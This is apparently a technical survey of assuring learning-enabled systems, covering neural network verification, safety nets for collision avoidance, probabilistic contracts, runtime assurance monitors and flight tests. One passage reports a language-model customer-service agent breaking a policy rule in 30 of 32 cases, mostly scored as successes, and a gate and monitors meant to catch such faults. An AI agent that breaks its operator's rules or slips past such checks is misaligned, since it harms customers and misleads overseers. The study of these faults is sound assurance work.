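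### Joining the two results

After a successful solver run, Vehicle stores the result with a hash of the network file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. It then exports the specification to the proof assistant, where the network appears as an unknown function with an axiom stating that it meets ψ. Vehicle's *Exporting to Agda* shows the two commands that do this for the crosswind car. Daggitt and colleagues proved the crosswind theorem in the proof assistants Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra.

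Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) had already split proofs in this way in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. They start with a control envelope, which describes the safe actions in each state, and prove it correct in a logic for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. They then derive a specification for the network from the envelope and use a solver to check that the network meets it. On a benchmark for vertical collision avoidance between aircraft, they proved safety for all time in some scenarios and listed every region containing counterexamples in the unsafe ones.

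They joined the solver's result to the logical proof by hand, however, so no program checked that both used the same specification. Their solver accepts specifications with polynomials, such as a braking distance that depends on the square of the speed, whereas Marabou accepts only linear ones. Vehicle rejects nonlinear specifications with an error message.

Even when a program joins the results, the proof assistant accepts the solver's answer without checking it. A fault in Marabou or in Vehicle's compiler could therefore introduce a false axiom. Daggitt and colleagues consider a mismatch between Vehicle and the proof assistant unlikely because Vehicle's language is small. Researchers have built a checker in Imandra for proofs that a solver writes out. It could eventually remove the need to trust the solver's answer, but Vehicle does not yet use it.

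The antibiotic example also has a small mismatch, because the exported statements do not imply the premise that the theorem needs. The premise allows no further dose when the concentration is exactly at the limit. Marabou has difficulty with strict inequalities, so the researchers adapted the specification. The exported file in the paper's appendix guarantees only that the dose is below 0.001 when the concentration is within 1% of the limit. Such a dose could take the concentration from 30 to 30.00004, though the excess would not matter to a patient.

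### Collision avoidance in aircraft

Most early work on neural network solvers used ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in tables. The tables need at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight computer may have 512 MB, so researchers trained small networks to reproduce them.

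Reluplex, a solver from 2017, proved ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks, such as what they advise when the other aircraft is far away. It showed that solvers could prove useful facts about real networks, but its running time grows exponentially with network size. Each property covers only selected situations, so a network can satisfy all ten and still give wrong advice in others.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, instead run the network at every point on the original table's grid of inputs and compare its advice with the table's. Wherever the two differ, they store the correct advice in a second, smaller table. In operation, the software checks the second table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry there. The combination, which they call a safety net, agrees with the original table at every grid point however poor the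 network is, though a worse network makes the second table larger.

They built safety nets for two simplified open-source systems, HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents:

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points, all networks together | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Grid points where the network is right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
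| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the correction tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

On a workstation, computing an answer takes about 20 microseconds for HCAS and 46 for VCAS, and the real system needs only one answer per second. At 46 microseconds each, repeating the check of all 36.5 million VCAS points would take about half an hour.

Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB of the ACAS X tables and report a large saving. But HCAS and VCAS have far fewer grid points than ACAS X. A plain list with one byte of advice per grid point would take about 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, each less than the corresponding safety net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB. It is still unknown whether the method saves memory at the scale of the real system.

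The guarantee also holds only at the grid points. In operation, the software rounds each situation to the nearest grid point, and the spacing can be wide: 9 degrees for the direction of the other aircraft, and 8,000 ft for its distance when that is above 40,000 ft. If the other aircraft is 43,900 ft away, the software gives the advice for 40,000 ft. An earlier safety net, from 2021, came with a proof of agreement throughout the boxes between grid values, but only for one pair of speeds and one value of the time to closest approach. HCAS likewise assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 ft/s, or about 118 knots, while the standard for ACAS Xu covers speeds up to 600 knots.

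Agreement with the table is a specification for the network, like ψ in the crosswind proof. The argument also needs a separate proof that any controller that follows the table avoids collisions. Teuber and colleagues found unsafe scenarios in their benchmark, so this cannot be assumed. Christensen and colleagues argue that their check meets several of the European aviation regulator's proposed objectives for learned components, but those objectives concern how faithfully the network reproduces the table.

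### Large inputs, rounding and retraining

An exhaustive check becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Each HCAS network has three inputs and 53,792 grid points. Adding the two speeds as inputs, with 20 values each, would multiply the number of points by 400, to about 21.5 million. For the full range of conditions in the ACAS Xu standard, Christensen and colleagues estimate 1.2 billion points per network.

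Solvers do not have to try every input, but they need a specification in terms of the inputs, which vision networks lack.

Rounding makes the deployed network differ from the verified one. Vehicle treats a network's calculations as exact arithmetic on real numbers, while the deployed network stores each number in 4 to 32 bits. Daggitt and colleagues cite evidence that this difference can make solvers' own results wrong, and they describe how best to handle it as an open problem.

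Suppose the crosswind controller stores its output in 8 bits. The specification allows outputs between −11 and 11, so the 256 available values are about 0.086 apart, and rounding can change the output by up to 0.043. This could push a network that barely meets the limit of 1.25 over it. Engineers could verify the network against a limit of 1.2 instead, but they would also have to show that rounding in the earlier layers adds less than the remaining 0.007. An exhaustive check avoids this problem if engineers run it on the same hardware and software that the aircraft will use.

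Retraining changes the network's weights, so the solver's result no longer applies. In Agda and Rocq, Vehicle checks the hash of the network file against the stored one, and the proof fails if they differ. The versions for Isabelle/HOL and Imandra do not yet check the hash, so teams using them have to track changes to the file themselves. After retraining, a team must run the solver again, which can take hours or days for a large network, but it does not have to repeat the proof about the car. For a safety net, engineers have to repeat the comparison at every grid point and build a new correction table.

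## Combining proofs, tests and supplier guarantees in one figure

The contracts in one system usually rest on different kinds of evidence. For the rover in the nuclear waste store, the evidence ranged from model checking to simulated runs. A proof gives a yes or a no, tests give a count of successes and failures, and a supplier may offer a percentage. Engineers can combine these by assigning a probability to each contract and calculating what the probabilities imply for the whole system. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory for this and a tool of the same name. The tool builds on Scenic, a programming language for describing the situations a system may meet and how often each occurs.

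### Probability and confidence

A contract holds with 99% probability if, in the long run, 99% of randomly chosen runs satisfy it. This probability depends on both the component and how often each situation occurs. A perception unit that performs worse in rain is less likely to satisfy its contract in a wet city than in a dry one.

Nobody can measure this probability exactly, so the tool calculates a lower bound and attaches a confidence to it. At 99.9% confidence, if engineers repeated the whole test campaign many times, at least 99.9% of the campaigns would give a bound no higher than the true probability. If a vehicle completes 1,000 runs without a failure, its success probability is at least 99.31% at 99.9% confidence, or at least 99.70% at 95% confidence. Both bounds come from the same data, but the second has a greater risk of being wrong.

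Vacuous runs, in which a contract's assumption fails, can inflate the bound. In the earlier example, 480 of the perception supplier's 500 approaches were foggy and so broke the assumption. Counting all 500 gives a bound of 98.6% at 99.9% confidence, while the 20 clear approaches alone support only 70.8%. ScenicProver counts vacuous runs as successes but also reports how many there were, so a reviewer can allow for them.

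The tool accepts three kinds of evidence. Tests yield a bound by the method described below. A proof checked by the proof assistant Lean counts as a probability of 1. For anything else, such as a supplier's guarantee, the user enters a probability and a confidence, and the tool takes them as given.

### How many tests a low failure rate needs

ScenicProver calculates its test-based bounds with a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If *k* of *n* independent runs succeed, the lower bound at confidence *c* is the success probability *p* at which *k* or more successes would occur with a probability of exactly 1 − *c*. If every run succeeds, this condition is simply *p*ⁿ = 1 − *c*, which gives

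*p* = (1 − *c*)^(1/*n*) and *n* = ln(1 − *c*) / ln(*p*)

At 99.9% confidence, the number of failure-free runs grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure:

| Success probability to show | Failure-free runs needed |
|---|---|
| 99% | about 690 |
| 99.9% | about 6,900 |
| 99.99% | about 69,000 |
| 99.9999% | about 6.9 million |

A single failure raises the last figure to about 9.2 million.

The method requires engineers to fix the number of runs in advance. If they keep testing until the bound looks good enough, the stated confidence no longer applies. ScenicProver avoids this by taking the number of runs from the user or deriving it from a time budget.

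The runs must also be independent. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, gives an example from a customer-service software benchmark that ran each of 114 tasks four times. One rule was never broken in the 456 runs. If all the runs were independent, the violation rate would be at most 0.66% at 95% confidence. But four attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome, so Huang counts only the 114 tasks as independent, which raises the bound to 2.6%.

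Some methods look for rare failures more efficiently by restarting simulations from runs that have already come close to failing. These methods do not necessarily provide the upper bound on failure probability that a safety argument needs. Huang points out that one of them, SCARCE, guarantees a lower bound instead.

### Adding up the risks

If one component meets its contract with a probability of at least *p*₁ and another with a probability of at least *p*₂, both contracts hold with a probability of at least *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1. For example, if the components fail in at most 2% and 3% of runs, at most 5% of runs contain a failure, so both components work in at least 95%. The worst case occurs when the two never fail in the same run, and any overlap between their failures raises the probability that both work.

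If ten components are each 99% reliable, adding their failure probabilities shows only that the whole system is at least 90% reliable. Assuming that the components fail independently raises this only to 90.4% (0.99¹⁰). For the whole system to reach 99%, each component needs 99.9%, which takes about 6,900 failure-free runs per component instead of 690.

Combining results also lowers the confidence, because any of the bounds could be wrong. Vin and colleagues multiply the confidences, assuming that each piece of evidence was gathered independently, so two results at 99.9% give 99.8001%. Huang instead adds up the shortfalls from 100%, which gives 99.8% and doesn't require independence. For ten results at 99.9%, the two methods give 99.004% and 99%, so there is little reason to assume independence.

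A more serious dependence arises when all the tests share a simulator. Suppose its wet roads have more grip than real ones. The braking, steering and stability tests then all give bounds that are too high for a real vehicle, even if the test campaigns are run independently. Each bound is still correct for the simulated vehicle. Neither rule corrects the error, because both start from the bounds and nobody knows how far off they are.

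### An emergency brake with three sensors

Vin and colleagues demonstrate their tool on a simulated car that must stay more than 5 m behind the car ahead. Three sensors measure the distance, and a filter passes on the median of their readings. A safety filter in the control system orders full braking when the reported distance falls below a threshold that depends on the car's speed. The brakes must then slow the car by a set amount at each step.

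The radar supplier guarantees an error of at most 0.1 m if the car ahead is at least 1.8 m wide. The laser sensor's supplier guarantees the same accuracy if there is no rain or snow in the air. The camera has no guarantee. When both suppliers' conditions hold, the radar and laser readings are within 0.1 m of the true distance. The median of the three readings cannot lie outside the range of these two, so it is also within 0.1 m, however wrong the camera is. Both conditions hold in about 35% of the situations in the study. In these situations the accuracy of perception follows from the guarantees and a Lean proof about the filter, so the team needs to simulate only the other 65%.

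To merge the two parts, ScenicProver draws situations at random and checks the weather and the width of the car ahead before starting each simulation. If the guarantees cover the situation, it counts a success and skips the simulation. This avoids weighting each bound by how often its conditions occur, which would require knowing the frequencies exactly. In eight hours, ScenicProver counted 1,876 successes without simulation and another 3,446 in 3,643 simulated runs. With 5,322 successes in 5,519 situations, the bound for perception is 95.59% at 99.9% confidence.

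Vin and colleagues compare this structured analysis with a baseline that had the same eight hours. The evidence was as follows:

| Contract | Baseline | Structured analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: distance within 0.1 m | tests in all conditions: 92.55% | guarantees and proof in 35% of conditions, tests in the rest: 95.59% |
| Speedometer: exact speed | assumed | assumed |
| Controller: full braking when too close | Lean proof | Lean proof |
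| Brakes: set loss of speed at each step | assumed: 99% | assumed: 99% |
| **Car: more than 5 m from the car ahead** | **91.55%** | **94.59%** |

The last row follows from the combination rule: 92.55 + 99 − 100 = 91.55, and 95.59 + 99 − 100 = 94.59. Both results have a confidence of 99.8%, because perception and the brakes each have 99.9%. Another Lean proof shows that the component contracts together imply the car's contract.

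Vin and colleagues also report that the structured analysis gave a stronger result after 15 minutes than the baseline did after eight hours. At the full campaign's average speed and failure rate, 15 minutes of testing would give a bound of only about 89%. Part of the early lead is therefore probably due to luck, with fewer failures than usual in the first runs.

### What the baseline was

The assurance cases in the appendix show that the baseline used the same contracts, controller proof and assumption about the brakes as the method it was compared with. It differed only in ignoring the suppliers' guarantees and simulating perception in all conditions. The main text is therefore inaccurate when it describes the baseline as testing the system as a monolith, meaning as a single unit. The gain of about three percentage points is the benefit of using the suppliers' guarantees, and the experiment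 doesn't show that splitting up the car is better than testing it whole.

A true whole-system test would count the runs in which the car came within 5 m of the car ahead. It might well have given a higher bound than either analysis, because a distance error of more than 0.1 m does not always bring the car too close. If the car had stayed at least 5 m behind the car ahead in all 3,594 runs that the baseline counted, the bound would have been 99.8%.

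Results in the appendix also cast doubt on the guarantees themselves. If the guarantees held in the simulator, perception would never fail in the easy 35% of conditions, so tests in all conditions would show a lower failure rate than tests in the hard conditions alone. Instead, perception failed in 220 of 3,594 runs (6.1%) in all conditions and in 197 of 3,643 (5.4%) in the hard ones. A perception system that met the structured bound of 95.59% would average at most about 158 failures in 3,594 runs. The observed 220 is far too many to be chance. Either one of the simulated sensors (radar or laser) sometimes breaks its guarantee, or the two analyses tested different systems. In the first case, the derivation of the 94.59% fails even for the simulated car.

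The second case study, an inspection drone that must stay more than 1 m from a wall and the ground, has a genuine whole-system baseline. In eight hours, the baseline completed 1,752 simulated runs without a failure, which gives a lower bound of 99.61% on the success rate at 99.9% confidence. In the same time, the structured analysis completed 1,738 runs without a failure and counted another 1,980 as successes because they took place in conditions covered by guarantees for the drone's two positioning systems and its response to commands. Its bound is 99.81% at the same confidence, so the highest failure rate compatible with the evidence fell by about half, from 0.39% to 0.19%.

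The drone study also suggests that the proofs may become faster to write. People wrote the Lean proofs for the car by hand, which took significant time, while the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. ScenicProver uses the contracts to generate the statements that need proof, and Lean checks each proof, so a faulty proof would not pass.

### Limits of the result

The simulation models the car's sensors as short formulas that add an error to the true distance. The radar is more likely to fail when the car ahead is narrow, the laser is more likely to fail in rain or snow, and the camera adds a little random noise. The camera represents a machine-learning system, but the simulation contains no neural network or images. The study therefore tests how ScenicProver combines evidence, but provides no evidence about learned perception.

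Four of the inputs are assumptions: the radar guarantee, the laser guarantee, the exact speedometer and the 99% for the brakes. The tool treats the first three as certain, though a real supplier might offer only 99%. If the radar and laser guarantees each failed in 1% of the runs they cover, the combined bound would fall by up to 0.7 percentage points (2% of 35%). The bound for the car could never exceed the 99% assumed for the brakes, however many perfect perception tests the team ran.

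The result also depends on the frequencies in the Scenic program. If the hard conditions made up 90% of driving instead of 65%, the same evidence would support only about 93%. The contract for the car covers speeds up to 5.4 m/s (19 km/h), and each run has a finite length, so the result does not extend to faster or indefinite driving. Vin and colleagues state that their test-based bounds are sound only for the simulated system, and they leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

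### The failure rates that safety-critical uses demand

With a bound of 94.59%, the car could still fail in up to 5.4% of runs. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works out the requirement for a much less critical function in aviation, an alert that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The pilots are still responsible for seeing the sign, so losing the alert counts as a minor failure, which aviation guidance allows up to once in 1,000 flight hours. The safety assessment divides this allowance among the possible causes, so the sign detector may miss a sign in at most 0.02% of taxi operations.

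The car's bound allows a failure rate about 270 times as high, and the drone's about nine times as high. The comparison is rough because a simulated run and a taxi operation are different units. Showing a rate of 0.02% by tests alone at 99.9% confidence would take about 34,500 failure-free runs. The car's simulations took 6.9 seconds each, so these runs would take 66 hours on the same equipment. Showing a rate of one in a million would take a year and a half. Showing one in a billion, the hourly rate for the worst airliner failures, would take about 1,500 years if each run stood for an hour of flight.

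More computers would shorten these times, but they would not make the simulator more realistic. If its errors hide a failure that occurs once in 10,000 real runs, millions of simulated runs cannot support a claim that the system fails only once in a million runs.

Supplier guarantees and proofs reduce the number of simulation runs only in proportion to the situations they cover. Covering 35% of situations reduces the runs by 35%, and covering about half, as in the drone study, reduces them by about half. Reducing 6.9 million runs to 69,000 would require covering 99%.

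Combining several readings can reduce the failure rate much further, but only if the errors are independent enough. Pai's detector examines 12 successive camera images and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. If the network missed the sign in 10% of images and the misses were independent, the chance of seven or more misses in 12 images would be about 0.005%, well within the allowance of 0.02%. The allowance would permit a miss rate of up to 12.4% per image. Pai calculates that engineers need 26,393 independent samples to estimate the network's error rate to within 1.2 percentage points, half the difference between 10% and 12.4%.

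But successive images are not independent. If glare hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next. In the extreme case where the network either detects the sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12, the detector misses 10% of signs, which is 500 times the allowance. Pai acknowledges that the independence assumption is false and uses it only to set requirements. He says engineers must not use the same calculation to verify the finished detector. A detector whose network meets the 10% requirement could still miss far too many signs, so engineers also have to measure how often the whole detector misses a sign in realistic image sequences.

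### Contracts and evidence for language-model agents

Two works from 2026 apply probabilistic contracts and methods for tracking mixed evidence to language-model agents. These are programs in which a language model plans and acts, either through software tools or by controlling a machine.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes three successive layers of checks, each with its own contract. Its example is a care-home robot told to visit three rooms, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone who is resting. The first layer compares the robot's plan with the instruction and the home's rules. The second checks whether the current surroundings are within the operational design domain, and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third limits the robot's movements and forces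 as it acts. Each layer's guarantee becomes the next layer's assumption.

Bensalem and colleagues argue for three layers because the necessary information becomes available at different times. Nobody can check a plan against the state of a corridor before the robot has observed the corridor, or check a movement before it begins. This is a good reason to check at each stage. The claim that no design can manage with fewer layers is harder to test, because they count a single component that performs the checks one after another as three layers with hidden boundaries.

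The paper reports no experiments, and its figures are illustrative. With success probabilities of 95%, 90% and 92% for the three layers, the combination rule gives a lower bound of 95 + 90 + 92 − 200 = 77%. The paper suggests raising this bound by adding the probabilities that two layers fail together, here 2% for each of the three pairs, which gives 83%. But 83% is not a valid lower bound, and the exact value in the paper's own table is lower, at 82.6%. The calculation adds back too much because runs in which all three layers fail are counted in all three pairs.

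The table also gives 85.7% for the same probability, calculated by multiplying the first layer's success rate by each later layer's success rate on plans that passed the earlier layers. Both formulas are exact, so the results differ because the illustrative inputs are inconsistent. Multiplying conditional rates is sound, but a team would have to measure every rate on the same agent and mix of tasks.

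Bensalem and colleagues describe why such measurements are difficult. Each step of an agent's run depends on earlier steps, so the steps are not independent tests. If several layers use the same language model, one misunderstanding can make them all fail. The simple combination rule remains valid in that case, though it may be too pessimistic. The rates also change when the developer updates the model or the tasks change, so the team must measure them again. Bensalem and colleagues regard ScenicProver as the closest existing model for such estimates but say nobody has yet extended it to language-model agents.

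Huang works with recorded runs and examines which claims the available evidence supports. His ledger lists each requirement and the kind of evidence it needs: an exact guarantee, a clean record on a named set of tests, or a bound on the risk in actual use. Evidence counts only if it is of the right kind and comes from the same version of the system and the same set or distribution of tasks. The ledger marks each requirement as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed.

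Huang applied it to the 456 customer-service runs, in which an agent handled telephone and data problems for simulated customers. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, so the failure counts are weak evidence about current agents. Under the benchmark's own scoring, 231 runs failed. Adding a check of 19 policy rules raised the number of runs with a suspected fault to 391. Adding a check for actions not adequately supported by what the agent had seen raised it to 401, and adding a trained alarm raised it to 407. Huang does not treat the other 49 runs as compliant, because they might contain faults that none of the methods checks for.

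One rule forbids the agent to restore a phone line after a record has shown that its contract has ended. The situation arose in 32 runs, and the agent broke the rule in 30 of them. The benchmark scored 22 of those 30 as successes because it checks the outcome and not every step. Huang then added a gate, a piece of software that refuses any forbidden restoration. The rule always holds for an agent with the gate, provided that every restoration request passes through the gate and the gate retains the contract record. In a replay of the recorded requests, the gate refused all 30. The replay did not show what the agent would have done after a refusal, and the result does not apply to an agent without the gate.

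The ledger guards against counting the same evidence twice, as could happen with the trained alarm. The alarm flagged 161 of the 231 runs that the benchmark had failed, compared with the 93 expected if the two were unrelated. Huang counts them as one source of evidence because the alarm was trained on the benchmark's verdicts. The alarm detected none of the 30 forbidden restorations. Engineers cannot learn about violations that the benchmark passes by measuring the failures it recognises more precisely.

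Apart from the gate, the ledger shows only that the agent never broke seven of the 20 rules in these 456 runs. It does not bound how often the agent would break the policy in real use. That would require runs that represent real customers' requests and a way to detect the violations that the benchmark misses.

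## Monitoring assumptions in operation and switching to a backup

Some assumptions concern events that happen only after deployment. No test beforehand can show that the weather will stay clear, that a driver will never press both pedals at once, or that a network will read every future image correctly. Engineers can use runtime assurance, which checks such an assumption while the system runs and switches to a simpler component when the assumption fails. The monitor that stops the TaxiNet aircraft at the first unacceptable reading is one example.

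### The Simplex architecture

The usual design is the Simplex architecture. A complex component, such as a neural controller, normally controls the system. A monitor watches this component, and a switch passes on either the component's commands or those of a simple, verified backup. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update controllers while the system ran.

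Let S be a set of safe states from which the backup can keep the system safe. The contracts are then:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Complex component | nothing | nothing |
| Monitor | accurate measurements | selects the backup unless the complex component's command will keep the system in S until the next check |
| Switch | one selection at a time | passes on the selected command and no other |
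| Backup | system in S at takeover; working brakes or other actuators | system stays in S |

Suppose the system starts in S. At each check, the monitor either accepts a command that keeps the system in S or selects the backup, which also keeps it there. By induction, the system never leaves S. This holds even if the complex component produces random commands, although the backup would then be in control most of the time and the system would do little useful work.

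*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for a version in which the monitor, after rejecting a command, reports the violated constraint and requests a new command from the complex component. The backup takes over only if the new command is also unsafe. The proof requires that the monitor never accept an unsafe command, but allows it to reject safe ones.

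Shields and safety filters correct individual commands instead of handing control to a backup. If a controller requests an acceleration of 3 m/s² when the safe limit is 1 m/s², a filter can pass on 1 m/s². The correction needs the same guarantee that the table lists for the backup.

Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* describes a demonstration in which a neural network taxis an aircraft. His team at Collins Aerospace checked the architecture's contracts in AGREE and used several different monitors. The system remained safe despite defects in the network.

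### What ASTM F3269 asks for

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, applies this architecture to aircraft, mainly uncrewed ones. It is for functions that developers cannot assure by the usual aviation methods, such as machine learning or bought-in software without source code. It adds an input manager, which checks the range, format, timing and consistency of data before the monitor or backup uses them. Developers must also:

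- build the monitor, switch, backup and input manager to the level of assurance that the safety assessment requires
- define bounds that the system must never cross, and an earlier threshold at which the backup takes over
- account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery
- prevent harmful jolts during switching, and detect failures of the runtime assurance components themselves
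- operate the system only where both a monitor and a backup work

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain that the protective components need the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. If its failure could be catastrophic, they need level A. The last requirement in the list has a formula. With D for the conditions in which a component has been shown to work, the permitted conditions are

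D = (D_backup 1 ∪ D_backup 2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_monitor 1 ∪ D_monitor 2 ∪ …)

If the only backup works at up to 20 m/s in any light, and the only monitor works at up to 30 m/s by day, the system may operate by day at up to 20 m/s.

ASTM presents runtime assurance as an alternative to assuring the complex function during design, though it warns against using it to make up for poor design. In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a set of NASA recommendations, Brat and Pai (2023) keep the existing assurance obligations on the complex function alongside runtime assurance, because they argue that the function may interact with the rest of the system in hazardous ways. For example, a complex component that shares a processor with the monitor could slow the monitor down. The table's entry of "nothing" for the complex function is therefore enough only if engineers isolate that function from the other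 components.

### Contract violations before a crash

In *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems* (SEFM 2024), Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta investigated which contracts fail before a crash. They ran InterFuser, an off-the-shelf AI driving agent, in the CARLA simulator on a three-lane highway with two other cars. The perception contract requires the agent to place each car in the correct lane, with a distance error of at most 2 m. The control contract requires it to brake when the estimated gap to a car ahead is no more than the braking distance plus 1 m. The researchers used OCRA to prove that these contracts, together with assumptions about the other cars, rule out a collision with a car in front.

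They then simulated 144 traffic situations, each in two kinds of weather. The 288 runs produced 62 crashes. For each crash, the researchers examined the unbroken period of danger that led up to it:

| Contract | Runs with a violation | Crashes with a violation in the final dangerous period |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 169 | 58 |
| Control | 127 | 52 |

One or both contracts were violated before 59 of the 62 crashes. In the other three, another car hit the agent's car from behind and dragged it forward, which the crash detector wrongly counted as a frontal collision. Splitting the control contract in two helped locate its failures. Among the 52 crashes where it was violated, the planner failed to recognise a danger in 49, and the software failed to brake for a recognised danger in 44.

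The contracts also exposed faults that counting crashes would miss. Perception violated its contract in at least 107 runs that ended without a crash.

The study shows how contracts can help diagnose faults during testing, but a car on the road could not use the same monitors because they compared the agent's estimates with the true positions, which are available only in the simulator. A violation may also come too late to act on. By the study's criterion, the car still had room to stop during the final dangerous period in only one of the 62 crashes. This criterion is strict because it requires room for a complete stop even when the car ahead is moving. But the agent's perception range was only 20 m, and a car braking at the assumed rate of 4.6 m/s² can stop within that distance only from 49 km/h or less.

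Goyal and colleagues found no violations of the assumptions about other traffic in these final periods and concluded that the assumptions were correct. But the assumptions apply only while the car has room to stop. In nearly all of these periods it did not, so the assumptions could not be violated. Over the complete runs, other cars violated one of the assumptions in 146 cases by cutting in too closely.

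### What to measure and when to switch

**What the monitor can observe.** A monitor in operation doesn't have the true positions that a simulator provides, so it needs another measurement that engineers can trust. Perception Simplex, the design that Bansal and colleagues extend, runs a conventional lidar program alongside the learned perception. The program is certain to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if *y* ≥ *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the lidar and the program.

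Suppose *k* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.1 m. The program then detects an obstacle 0.5 m high from 40 m away. With the brakes and 5 m margin from the earlier example, the vehicle can stop in time from 19.3 m/s. The program detects an obstacle 0.3 m high from only 20 m away, which lowers the safe speed to 12.3 m/s. The monitor's range therefore limits how fast the vehicle may drive, even if the neural network can detect obstacles from farther away.

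The braking threshold of 44.4 m is enough only if the controller reacts immediately. If the monitor checks every 0.1 s and needs another 0.1 s to decide and switch, a vehicle at 20 m/s can travel 4 m before it starts braking, so the threshold has to be 48.4 m.

Brat and Pai require developers to verify that **the backup is safe from every state in which it may be called**. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, check this during flight with software that repeatedly simulates the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state. The state is acceptable if the simulated aircraft stays within all limits and, within a fixed time, reaches a state from which the backup is known to keep it safe indefinitely.

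The backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn with radius *V*²/(*g* tan *φ*), where *V* is the speed and *φ* the bank angle. At 200 m/s and a bank of 60 degrees, the radius is 2.4 km. An aircraft flying straight at an airspace boundary must therefore start the manoeuvre more than 2.4 km before it, because rolling into the bank also takes time. A bank of 75 degrees reduces the radius to 1.1 km but subjects the pilot to 3.9 g.

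A weaker backup forces the monitor to intervene earlier. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) give a mobile robot several verified backups to switch between, which enlarges the region where the complex controller may act. The robot remained safe when they injected faults.

**When control may return.** ASTM allows the monitor to return control once the complex function behaves acceptably again, but advises designers to prevent rapid switching back and forth, known as chattering. The design in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) returns control only when the system is both safe and stable. Setting a stricter threshold for returning control than for taking it also helps prevent chattering. For example, a vehicle's backup might take over when an obstacle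 is 48.4 m away, and return control only after the next 60 m of road has been clear for two seconds.

### False alarms and missed violations

A monitor that makes ten decisions a second, with one false alarm per thousand decisions, causes a needless takeover every 100 seconds on average, or 36 an hour. If a real violation occurs once in 1,000 hours, there are 36,000 false alarms for each real violation. Limiting needless takeovers to one in 1,000 hours would require a false-alarm rate of one in 36 million decisions.

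A less sensitive monitor raises fewer false alarms but misses more violations. Suppose the monitor compares the distance reported by perception with the distance from a second sensor. When both work, the difference follows a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The monitor has to detect a fault that makes perception overstate the distance by 3 m.

| Alarm if the difference exceeds | Average time between false alarms | Faults missed at a single check |
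|---|---|---|
| 1.55 m | 100 seconds | 0.2% |
| 2.0 m | 53 minutes | 2.3% |
| 2.5 m | 4 days | 16% |

If the monitor misses a persistent fault, it may detect it at the next check 0.1 s later, but by then the vehicle has travelled another 2 m. Engineers can also require two alarms in a row before the backup takes over. With the 1.55 m threshold, this would reduce false takeovers to about one every 30 hours, but it would also delay takeover by 0.1 s. The 30-hour estimate assumes that successive errors are independent. If they are not, as with Pai's camera images, false takeovers would be much more frequent.

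More precise measurements reduce both false alarms and missed faults. If the standard deviation were 0.3 m, a threshold of 1.5 m would give one false alarm every four days and miss fewer than one fault in a million.

ASTM recommends that designers specify an acceptable false-alarm rate but gives no figure. Brat and Pai note that a higher rate may be tolerable where safety is more critical. Users must also find the rate acceptable. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) reports that airline pilots flew with two such systems for extended periods before deployment, mainly to check that the alerts were acceptable in normal operations.

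### Runtime assurance in flight

US Air Force F-16s already use runtime assurance. Their automatic ground collision avoidance system predicts an impact and warns the pilot. If the pilot does not respond, the system takes control and flies the aircraft clear of the ground. Here the unassured component is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious.

In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested their method on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in 14 test scenarios over five flights. Their software blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

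command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot + *λ* × backup, with *λ* = e^(−*βh*)

Here *h* is the remaining safety margin and *β* determines how sharply the software intervenes. Far from any limit, *λ* is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. When no margin remains, *λ* is 1 and the backup has full control.

The pilot deliberately tried to break different combinations of limits, which included an altitude floor and ceiling, an airspace boundary, and a g-force range of 0.2 to 4 g. The aircraft stayed within the altitude and airspace limits. The measured g-force went outside its limits by fractions of a g, because the software limited only the commanded value and the aircraft overshot it. The paper's 100% success rate therefore includes small violations.

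When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft oscillated gently up and down. The software also intervened relatively far from the floor. A sharper blending function could reduce both effects, but would leave the pilot less control near the limit. The guarantee depends on a model that treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind. The flights tested the method only with a human pilot, although its designers also intend it for AI pilots.

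NASA has also tested runtime assurance in flight. Ancel (2024) describes onboard software that monitored risks such as loss of control and nearby structures, and a series of tests in which the aircraft manoeuvred to avoid hazards.

### Shared faults and unsafe stops

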